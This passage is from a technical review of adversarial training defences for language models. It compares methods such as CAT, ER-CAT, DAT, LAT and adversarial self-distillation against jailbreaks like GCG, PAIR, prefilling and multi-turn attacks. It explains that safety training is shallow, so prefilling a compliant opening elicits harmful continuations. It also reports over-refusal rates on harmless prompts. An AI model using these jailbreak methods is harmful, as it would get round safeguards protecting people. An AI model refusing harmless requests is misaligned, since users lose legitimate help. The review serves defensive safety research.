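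| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | – | 90% | 100% | – |

Average ASR fell in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and in the other two plain CAPO had already stopped every attack. This consistency suggests that reweighting helps, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The researchers tuned r and κ separately for each model and method, which gave WARDEN more chances of a lucky run than the baselines had.

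Chance could account for large differences between plain CAT models. The paper tested two for Llama-3-8B, one already released and one trained for the paper. The released model had an average ASR of 1.3% and answered 85% of HARMLESS, while the retrained one had an average ASR of 6.3% and answered all of HARMLESS. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the released model and 22.5% against the retrained one. Most of WARDEN's effects on CAT are smaller than these differences.

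The largest gain was on Mistral with CAPO, where every kind of attack succeeded less often. Direct harmful requests succeeded on 13 of 40 prompts, down from 27, and GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 27.5%, but plain CAT was better on both measures. Reweighting also can't fix CAPO's relative target, because WARDEN gives the least weight to prompts that have met the target, even if the model still favours the harmful answer.

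On Llama-3-8B, the learned version of CAT stopped every attack but refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests. The undefended model's average attack success rate was only 5%, so training could add little robustness. The paper describes this as the main exception to its results, but Zephyr lost even more helpfulness with both reweighted versions of CAPO.

Reweighting could plausibly cause over-refusal. The harmful prompts with the highest losses may be those that look most like ordinary requests, and a model trained mainly on them could learn to refuse ordinary requests too. A simple way to investigate this would be to read the most heavily weighted prompts.

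The paper doesn't report XSTest compliance or the worst-case ASR that *MixAT* introduced. The worst-case ASR can't be lower than the ASR of the most successful attack, so it is at least 32.5% for the solved version of CAPO on Mistral.

### The inherited minus sign

WARDEN's formula for CAPO keeps the mistaken minus sign that Xhonneux and colleagues printed in front of the squared error. With that sign, the model would be trained in the wrong direction, and WARDEN would give harder examples less weight instead of more. The four losses in the earlier example would become −1, −1, −1 and −5, and the hard example's weight at a temperature of 1 would drop from 95% to 0.6%.

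Since most of the reweighted CAPO models became more robust than plain CAPO, the code presumably doesn't follow the formula as printed. A subtler mistake is possible, however. A programmer who noticed that training was going the wrong way might add a second minus sign outside the logarithm:

$$-\,T\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/T}\right)$$

where ℓᵢ is now the correct, positive loss. This trains the model in the right direction but still gives the hard example only 0.6% of the weight. The results alone can't exclude it, and the paper names no code release that would settle the question.

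Cerebras's public training library implements IPO correctly, as the square of the distance from 1/(2β), with no minus sign. Xhonneux's repository, which WARDEN's CAPO experiments build on, has a separate configuration for IPO runs, so anyone adding WARDEN to it should first check the sign there. A quick test is to print the weights for one batch and confirm that the largest belongs to the example furthest from its target. The formula for WARDEN with CAT has the correct signs.

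### A bound for linear transformers

ER-CAT comes from Fu and Wang's theoretical analysis of a much simpler model, a linear transformer whose attention layer has no softmax. The model receives N solved examples of a linear regression problem and has to predict the answer to one more. An attacker may change each of the last M examples by up to ρ. This represents an adversarial suffix. Training instead perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε, as CAT does.

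The bound depends on the singular values σᵢ of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Up to constant factors,

$$\text{error under attack} \;\lesssim\; \frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + \text{constant}$$

A larger training radius ε lowers the bound, so training on perturbed embeddings can protect against changes to the input itself. Very large singular values raise the bound, as does a very small one.

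A larger ε also shrinks the model's predictions toward zero, which the bound doesn't penalize. In the simplest case of one input feature with unit variance, many solved examples and an embedding that multiplies the input by w, Fu and Wang's solution predicts the correct answer times w²/(w² + ε²). The prediction is half the correct value at ε = w and a tenth at ε = 3w. For a very large ε, the model predicts zero for every input and no attack can change that, much as a chatbot could resist attacks by refusing every request. The constant in the bound is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero, so even a very low bound doesn't show that the model is useful.

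ER-CAT turns the result about singular values into a penalty on how much they vary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

where σ̄ is their mean and β is the weight of the penalty (unrelated to the β in CAPO). If the mean stays the same, making the singular values more equal reduces the sum of their fourth powers and raises the smallest one, and both changes lower the bound. In training, the largest singular value fell, the smallest rose and the mean changed by less than 2%. Fu and Wang remark that the reduction in spread may still have been too small. The penalty added between 9% and 36% to the training time.

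### ER-CAT on six models

Fu and Wang compared ER-CAT with plain CAT on 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The table gives the average success rate across the six attacks and the AlpacaEval win rate, which CAT had greatly reduced for Mistral.

| Model | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | Average ASR, CAT | Average ASR, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7% | 65.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
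| Mistral-7B | 15.8% | 29.1% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.5% | 65.8% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 29.7% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 74.1% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 40.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |

Vicuna and Mistral gave much better answers with ER-CAT but were slightly easier to attack. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-2 and Qwen became more robust but lost two or three points of win rate. Fu and Wang base their claim of a better trade-off on these four models. Gemma hardly changed, while Llama-3.1 lost 16 points of win rate with no overall gain in robustness.

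ER-CAT used a lower adversarial weight than plain CAT (0.1 versus 0.5), which seriously confounds the comparison. The lower weight alone could account for the results on Vicuna and Mistral. It doesn't explain why Llama-2 and Qwen became more robust, so the penalty may have helped on those models.

Fu and Wang also varied the attack radius. As it grew, plain CAT quickly lost utility on Vicuna, while ER-CAT was less affected. But if ER-CAT also had a lower adversarial weight than CAT in these runs, we would expect this pattern even without the penalty, because a lower weight reduces the effect of the whole adversarial term.

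### What the sweep over β shows

An experiment with β = 0 and an adversarial weight of 0.1 would separate the two changes. Fu and Wang say their sweep covers 0 to 1, but the smallest value they report is 0.2. The last row of the table shows plain CAT, which uses a larger adversarial weight.

| β | Vicuna win rate | Vicuna GCG ASR | Qwen win rate | Qwen GCG ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.0% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 16.8% |
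| 0.4 | 57.2% | 12.0% | 74.5% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 65.1% | 16.4% | 74.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% | 30.0% | 65.9% | 14.2% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 17.0% | 68.7% | 14.6% |
| 1.0 | 59.7% | 16.2% | 72.2% | 18.8% |
| Plain CAT | 36.7% | 12.6% | 77.1% | 20.6% |

Increasing β fivefold had no consistent effect on either model. Yet every Vicuna run in the sweep had a win rate at least 20 points above plain CAT's, which suggests a cause common to all six runs, and the lower adversarial weight is a likely one. Within the sweep, runs with higher win rates also tended to be easier to attack, so much of the variation seems to reflect a trade-off between win rate and robustness.

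Fu and Wang attribute the lack of a steady effect to AdamW, but as explained earlier, AdamW's rescaling doesn't undo a change in the balance between terms. Suppose the CAT loss has a gradient of +1 on one parameter and the penalty adds −2β. The sum is +0.6 at β = 0.2 and −1 at β = 1. If these gradients stay steady, AdamW takes steps of about the same length in both cases, but in opposite directions.

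AdamW treats only one regularizer separately: weight decay, which shrinks all weights toward zero. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, explains that ordinary Adam rescales the sum of the loss gradient and the regularizer's gradient, whereas AdamW applies weight decay outside this rescaling. ER-CAT's penalty is part of the loss, so AdamW rescales its gradient along with the rest of the loss gradient.

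Their explanation could still hold where the penalty supplies nearly all the gradient. This is plausible for the embedding layer, since the penalty sums terms for thousands of singular values. The explanation can't apply to the attention layers, which receive no gradient from the penalty. In those layers, cutting the adversarial weight by a factor of five shifts the balance toward the anchor.

If the penalty dominates the embedding layer, ER-CAT may work mainly by keeping the adversarial loss from changing the embeddings, and freezing them might work just as well. Three more runs per model would help distinguish these explanations: an adversarial weight of 0.1 without the penalty, 0.5 with the penalty, and 0.1 with frozen embeddings. Training ER-CAT on Vicuna takes about 18 minutes, and Fu and Wang have published their code.

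## What fixed target answers leave untrained

Neither reweighting the prompts nor regularizing the embeddings changes the target answers. For each harmful prompt, CAT and DAT raise the probability of one fixed refusal and lower the probability of one fixed harmful answer. The loss affects other possible responses only indirectly.

This matters most once a response has begun to comply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the response, so the model has to switch from complying to refusing partway through. A model that always opens with a refusal passes most jailbreak tests even if it can't do this.

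### Safety a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this gap in ordinary safety training. They compared chat models with their base models, token by token along harmful answers, and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat model complied 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

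Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first token's probability drops to zero, so the probability of the whole answer does too, even if every later token stays practically certain. The away loss, log p(ŷ), can likewise fall without limit when only the first token's probability falls. The model would then never start that answer itself, but would still finish it for anyone who supplied the first token.

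### Two gaps in the loss

In October 2026, Akhondzadeh and colleagues described this problem in two propositions. They define the recovery probability r(w) as the chance that a model continuing from the partial response w ends up refusing. It is an average over the possible next tokens v:

$$r(w) = \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, w)\; r(w \oplus v)$$

where w ⊕ v is w with v added. Recovery from w therefore depends only on the model's next-token probabilities at w and at the longer responses that begin with w. In this small tree of responses, the refusal target is "Sorry, I can't do that" and the harmful answer in the training data begins "Sure, here are the steps".

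```
start
├── Sorry, I can't do that.      toward loss raises this
├── Sure,
│   ├── here are the steps ...   away loss lowers this
│   ├── the first step is ...    no term scores this
│   └── but I can't help ...     no term scores this
└── Of course.
    ├── You will need ...        no term scores this
    └── Actually, I can't ...    no term scores this
```

Proposition 1 covers openings like "Of course", after which the loss never evaluates the model. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if, after "Of course", one always goes on to refuse and the other never does. Suppose both open with "Of course" 2% of the time under attack and refuse otherwise. The first model then refuses 100% of the time and the second 98%, a difference that a test could easily miss. If an attacker starts the response with "Of course", the refusal rates are 100% and 0%.

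Proposition 2 covers points like "Sure,", where the loss does evaluate the model but penalizes only "here", the next token of the harmful answer. The model can avoid the penalty by switching to "but" and refusing, or by switching to "the" and complying with different wording.

Both propositions assume that the next-token probabilities at different points in the tree can vary independently. In a real network, one set of weights produces all of these probabilities, so training on one branch usually changes the others. The propositions show that the loss doesn't determine what happens on the other branches, but only experiments can show what training does there.

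### Collapse onto one sentence

Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave 100 plain harmful requests to the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B that Hu and colleagues released, and sampled 1,000 responses to each. One sentence made up 99.66% of the 100,000 responses. It was presumably "Sorry, I can't do that", the model's only flat refusal on XSTest. The model gave 268 distinct responses, compared with 99,699 from the original model. The DAT version of Llama-3-8B gave one sentence 99.74% of the time.

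A model could become this repetitive while still assigning reasonable probability to other refusals. To check, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of refusals after 26 plain harmful requests, using at most the first 16 tokens. The table gives the change from the original model in average log-probability per token, in nats. The original Qwen model wrote the generic refusals without seeing any request.

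| Model | Its own usual refusal | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 |

DAT made one refusal more likely and all the others far less likely. The typical token's log-probability fell by 45.5 nats, which divides its probability by nearly 10²⁰. Self-distillation slightly raised the probability of all three kinds of refusal.

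I suspect the away loss caused most of this fall, because it had no cut-off in these runs. It could lower the probability of other refusals along with that of the harmful answers, through the squeezing effect. The Qwen model's harmful answers lost much more probability than the Llama model's, and its generic refusals also lost more, as I would expect if the away loss were the cause.

The collapse doesn't by itself make a model easier to attack. After two iterations of self-distillation on top of DAT, the Qwen model repeated one sentence even more often, in 99.89% of samples, yet its worst-case ASR was only 1%.

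### After a compliant opening

To test recovery directly, Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected 59 harmful answers that the original Qwen model had given to 30 requests. They gave each trained model the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens of an answer and sampled eight continuations. Without any of these tokens, the DAT and self-distilled models both refused almost every time. When given eight tokens, the DAT model almost never refused directly, while the self-distilled model still did in a substantial share of cases.

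However, the DAT model seldom complied and mostly produced broken text. For example, when given the opening lines of a keylogger script, it kept repeating the Chinese word for "why". An ordinary attack test would count this as a successful defence.

Recovery was better with self-distillation on only one of the two models. On the other, Llama-3-8B, the DAT model refused directly 16% of the time after eight tokens and the self-distilled model only 6%, and each complied 9% of the time.

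### Training on harmful openings

The most direct remedy is to include compliant openings in the training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y. Half the time they placed the first k tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, with k between 1 and 100, and minimized

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

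The training also included benign instructions, with the model's own original answers as targets. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% for five-token prefilling and from 57.0% to 4.5% for 40-token prefilling. GCG's success rate on one set of requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, although the training data contained no GCG prompts. The AlpacaEval win rate dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

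Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, added NPO, which pushes down the probability of the harmful answer but has less effect once that answer is much less likely than under the reference model. They call the combination DOOR. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to refusal tokens such as "cannot" that are much more likely under a safety-trained model than under the reference model. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, including those for a multi-turn attack that leads up to the harmful request over several messages.

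| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling ASR | GCG ASR | Multi-turn ASR | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Training the model to refuse after a harmful opening accounts for most of the protection against prefilling. The NPO term helped more against GCG, and none of the losses did much against multi-turn attacks. As with APL, the XSTest refusal rates are multiples of 1/450, so they probably include the unsafe prompts, and part of W-DOOR's increase may come from refusing prompts that should be refused.

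These losses extend training deeper into the harmful answer, but only on answers written in advance. Measurements can be limited in the same way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its training method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. The measurement used 200 fixed harmful answers, so it doesn't show how the model would continue a different one.

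Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues perturbed embeddings during training. CAT could use their idea with little extra compute by sometimes placing a few tokens of ŷ before the refusal when computing the toward loss on the attacked prompt.

### Refusals written by a model

Training can also use a different refusal for each request instead of one fixed sentence. Sheshadri and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals for LAT. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 responses from the LAT version of Llama-3-8B, 93,916 were distinct and the most common made up 0.78%. The varied targets probably help explain this, though the bound on LAT's away loss may also contribute. Despite this variety, the model was not robust. Its worst-case ASR was 96%, compared with 47% for DAT.

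LAT reduced harmful continuations after a compliant opening. Sheshadri and colleagues found that prefilling such an opening succeeded on 48.8% of requests against the original Llama-3-8B, 13.5% after refusal training without perturbations, and 6.8% after LAT. The effect of training on fixed answers can therefore carry over to other continuations, which is consistent with the two propositions but doesn't follow from them. The test counts only harmful continuations, so some of the improvement may come from the model producing broken text, as with DAT.

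The supervised runs by Akhondzadeh and colleagues give further evidence about varied targets. These runs trained toward the original model's answer to the unattacked request, up to 256 tokens long, with no away term in the loss. On Llama-3-8B, one iteration lowered the log-probability of generic refusals by 0.48 nats per token, compared with 9.60 for DAT, while a matching iteration of self-distillation raised it by 0.08. Training toward one written answer per prompt may therefore make other refusals a little less likely, but DAT's much larger effect needs another cause, such as the shared sentence or the away loss.

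### Adversarial self-distillation

Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) has no written target for harmful prompts. It trains one copy of the model, the student, and keeps a second copy, the teacher, frozen.

1. Text attacks search for prompts that break the current model on 100 harmful training requests, in about 228,000 attempts. Training keeps at most 16 successful prompts per request and attack, and drops any request that the teacher answers harmfully even without an attack.
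2. The student receives an attacked prompt x̃ and writes four responses of up to 256 tokens. A judge model selects the harmful ones, and the rest have no effect on the loss.
3. The teacher receives the clean request x, followed by the student's response. At every position, it computes its own next-token probabilities given what the student has written so far.
4. Training pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at each of these positions.
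5. The updated student becomes the teacher for the next iteration.

For one harmful response y, the loss is the reverse KL divergence averaged over positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, y_{1:t-1}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\big), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})$$

The full version multiplies each position's term by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, which partly corrects for updates to the student since it generated the response. The total loss also includes the reverse KL anchor on benign prompts.

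Suppose the student has written "Sure," under attack. The table compares one step of size 1 on the away loss, which penalizes "here", with one step on the ASD loss.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Away step | ASD step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "here" (complies) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| "the" (complies) | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.30 | −0.09 |
| "but" (refuses) | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.27 |

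The away step raises the other compliant token three times as much as the refusal. The ASD step lowers both compliant tokens and raises only the refusal, because the teacher scores every option.

*PolicyAlign* (2026), which uses a similar loss without attacks, chose reverse KL on the grounds that in safety training the student has to avoid unsafe responses but doesn't have to reproduce every response the teacher might give. *SafeSteer* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL in its safety training, also without attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not compare the two.

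### How far the teacher can help

A third proposition relates the student's recovery to the teacher's. Let K(w) be the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over everything that could follow w. Then

$$|r_{\text{student}}(w) - r_{\text{teacher}}(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

If the teacher turns back 90% of the time and K is 0.02, the student turns back at least 80% of the time. But K is summed over the rest of the response, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 200 tokens gives K = 2. The bound is then 1, which puts no limit on how far the student's rate can differ from the teacher's. The training loss is also an average over positions instead of a sum, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a small K.

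The bound also doesn't help if the teacher continues the harmful answer. *EOPSA* (2026), which applies self-distillation to reasoning models without adversarial prompts, reports that the teacher's guidance collapses late in responses that have already gone wrong. Telling the teacher to refuse, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues did for Llama, may not be enough, because *SafeSteer* found that such instructions produced refusals less reliably than changing the teacher's internal activations. Still, the trained student in the ASD experiments recovered more often than its first teacher did, so repeated iterations can apparently improve on the original model.

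### Results against DAT

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested ASD and DAT on the same 100 harmful requests. In the table, "repeated request" means they sampled 1,000 responses to the unmodified request and counted the request as broken if any response was harmful.

| Model | Worst-case ASR | PAIR | Inpainting | Repeated request | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 35% | 11% | 1% | 50.0% |
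| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 3% | 11% | 1% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 38% | 15% | 0% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 44.0% |

The Llama result is the better evidence for ASD because compliance is about the same for both methods. However, the choice of checkpoint makes the result look slightly better, since the worst-case ASR was 14% after two further iterations and 16% after three.

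Most of ASD's advantage over DAT comes from the PAIR attack. Without PAIR, the worst-case ASR on Qwen would be 11% or 12% for ASD and between 11% and 19% for DAT. On Llama it would be 8% for ASD and between 15% and 17% for DAT. ASD's training included PAIR prompts for other requests and DAT's did not, so the training attacks could explain much of the gap. PAIR's strength also varies with the implementation. When Hu and colleagues tested the same DAT models, PAIR succeeded on 0% of requests for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

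ASD trains on text prompts, so these experiments test a different outer loss but don't show how it would work with embedding-space attacks. The loss doesn't require attacks to be text, though, so the student could write its responses with δ added to the prompt's embeddings while the teacher reads the clean prompt. This would replace the compute-intensive search for text attacks, but training would still have to sample full responses.

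A fair comparison would train the three-term loss and ASD on the same attacked prompts, with the same anchor, and compare their robustness at equal XSTest compliance. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they lack matched comparisons, including one that replaces the student's fresh responses with fixed ones. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text and how much from the teacher's full set of probabilities.

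### Dropping the harmful target from the attack

The inner loop also needs a written target answer, ŷ, which the attack tries to elicit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that relying on one fixed answer exposes the model to only one kind of compliance, while real jailbreaks also elicit role-play, computer code and answers in other languages.

Their attack does not need a harmful target answer. It learns a set of directions v₁ to v_K and adds them one at a time to the model's activations at an early layer. For each direction, it measures the average change c_k at a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. It then adjusts the directions to maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K]. For two changes of length 1, the norm is 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The attack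 therefore favours directions whose effects are large and different from one another.

The outer loss still uses written refusals, but has no away term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, v_k) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The benign term applies the same perturbation v_k to the model in training and uses KL divergence to keep its predictions close to the original model's over the original model's answers. CAT perturbs only harmful prompts, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it detects a perturbation. Perturbing benign prompts too removes that shortcut.

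Chen and colleagues report StrongREJECT scores, in which a judge rates how harmful each response is, so the scores aren't comparable with attack success rates. The table averages their scores over seven attacks and also gives the share of harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench.

| Model | Measure | Original | LAT | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmfulness | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
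| Qwen2.5-7B | Over-refusal | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmfulness | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmfulness | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Over-refusal | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

The target-free models had the lowest average harmfulness in all three cases, and on Qwen and Llama they also refused fewer harmless prompts than LAT or DAT. The clearest gain was against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code, with a score of 8.3 on Llama compared with 19.0 for DAT. The over-refusal results may be too favorable because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench.

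To test whether diversity caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with no perturbation, with one direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer, with the 64 most dissimilar of their 512 directions, and with all 512. The 64 directions worked as well as the full set, so most of the 512 were unnecessary. Both sets did better than the single targeted direction, but they differed from it in three ways: they had more directions, more diversity, and no fixed target. A run with 64 similar directions would show whether diversity matters by itself.
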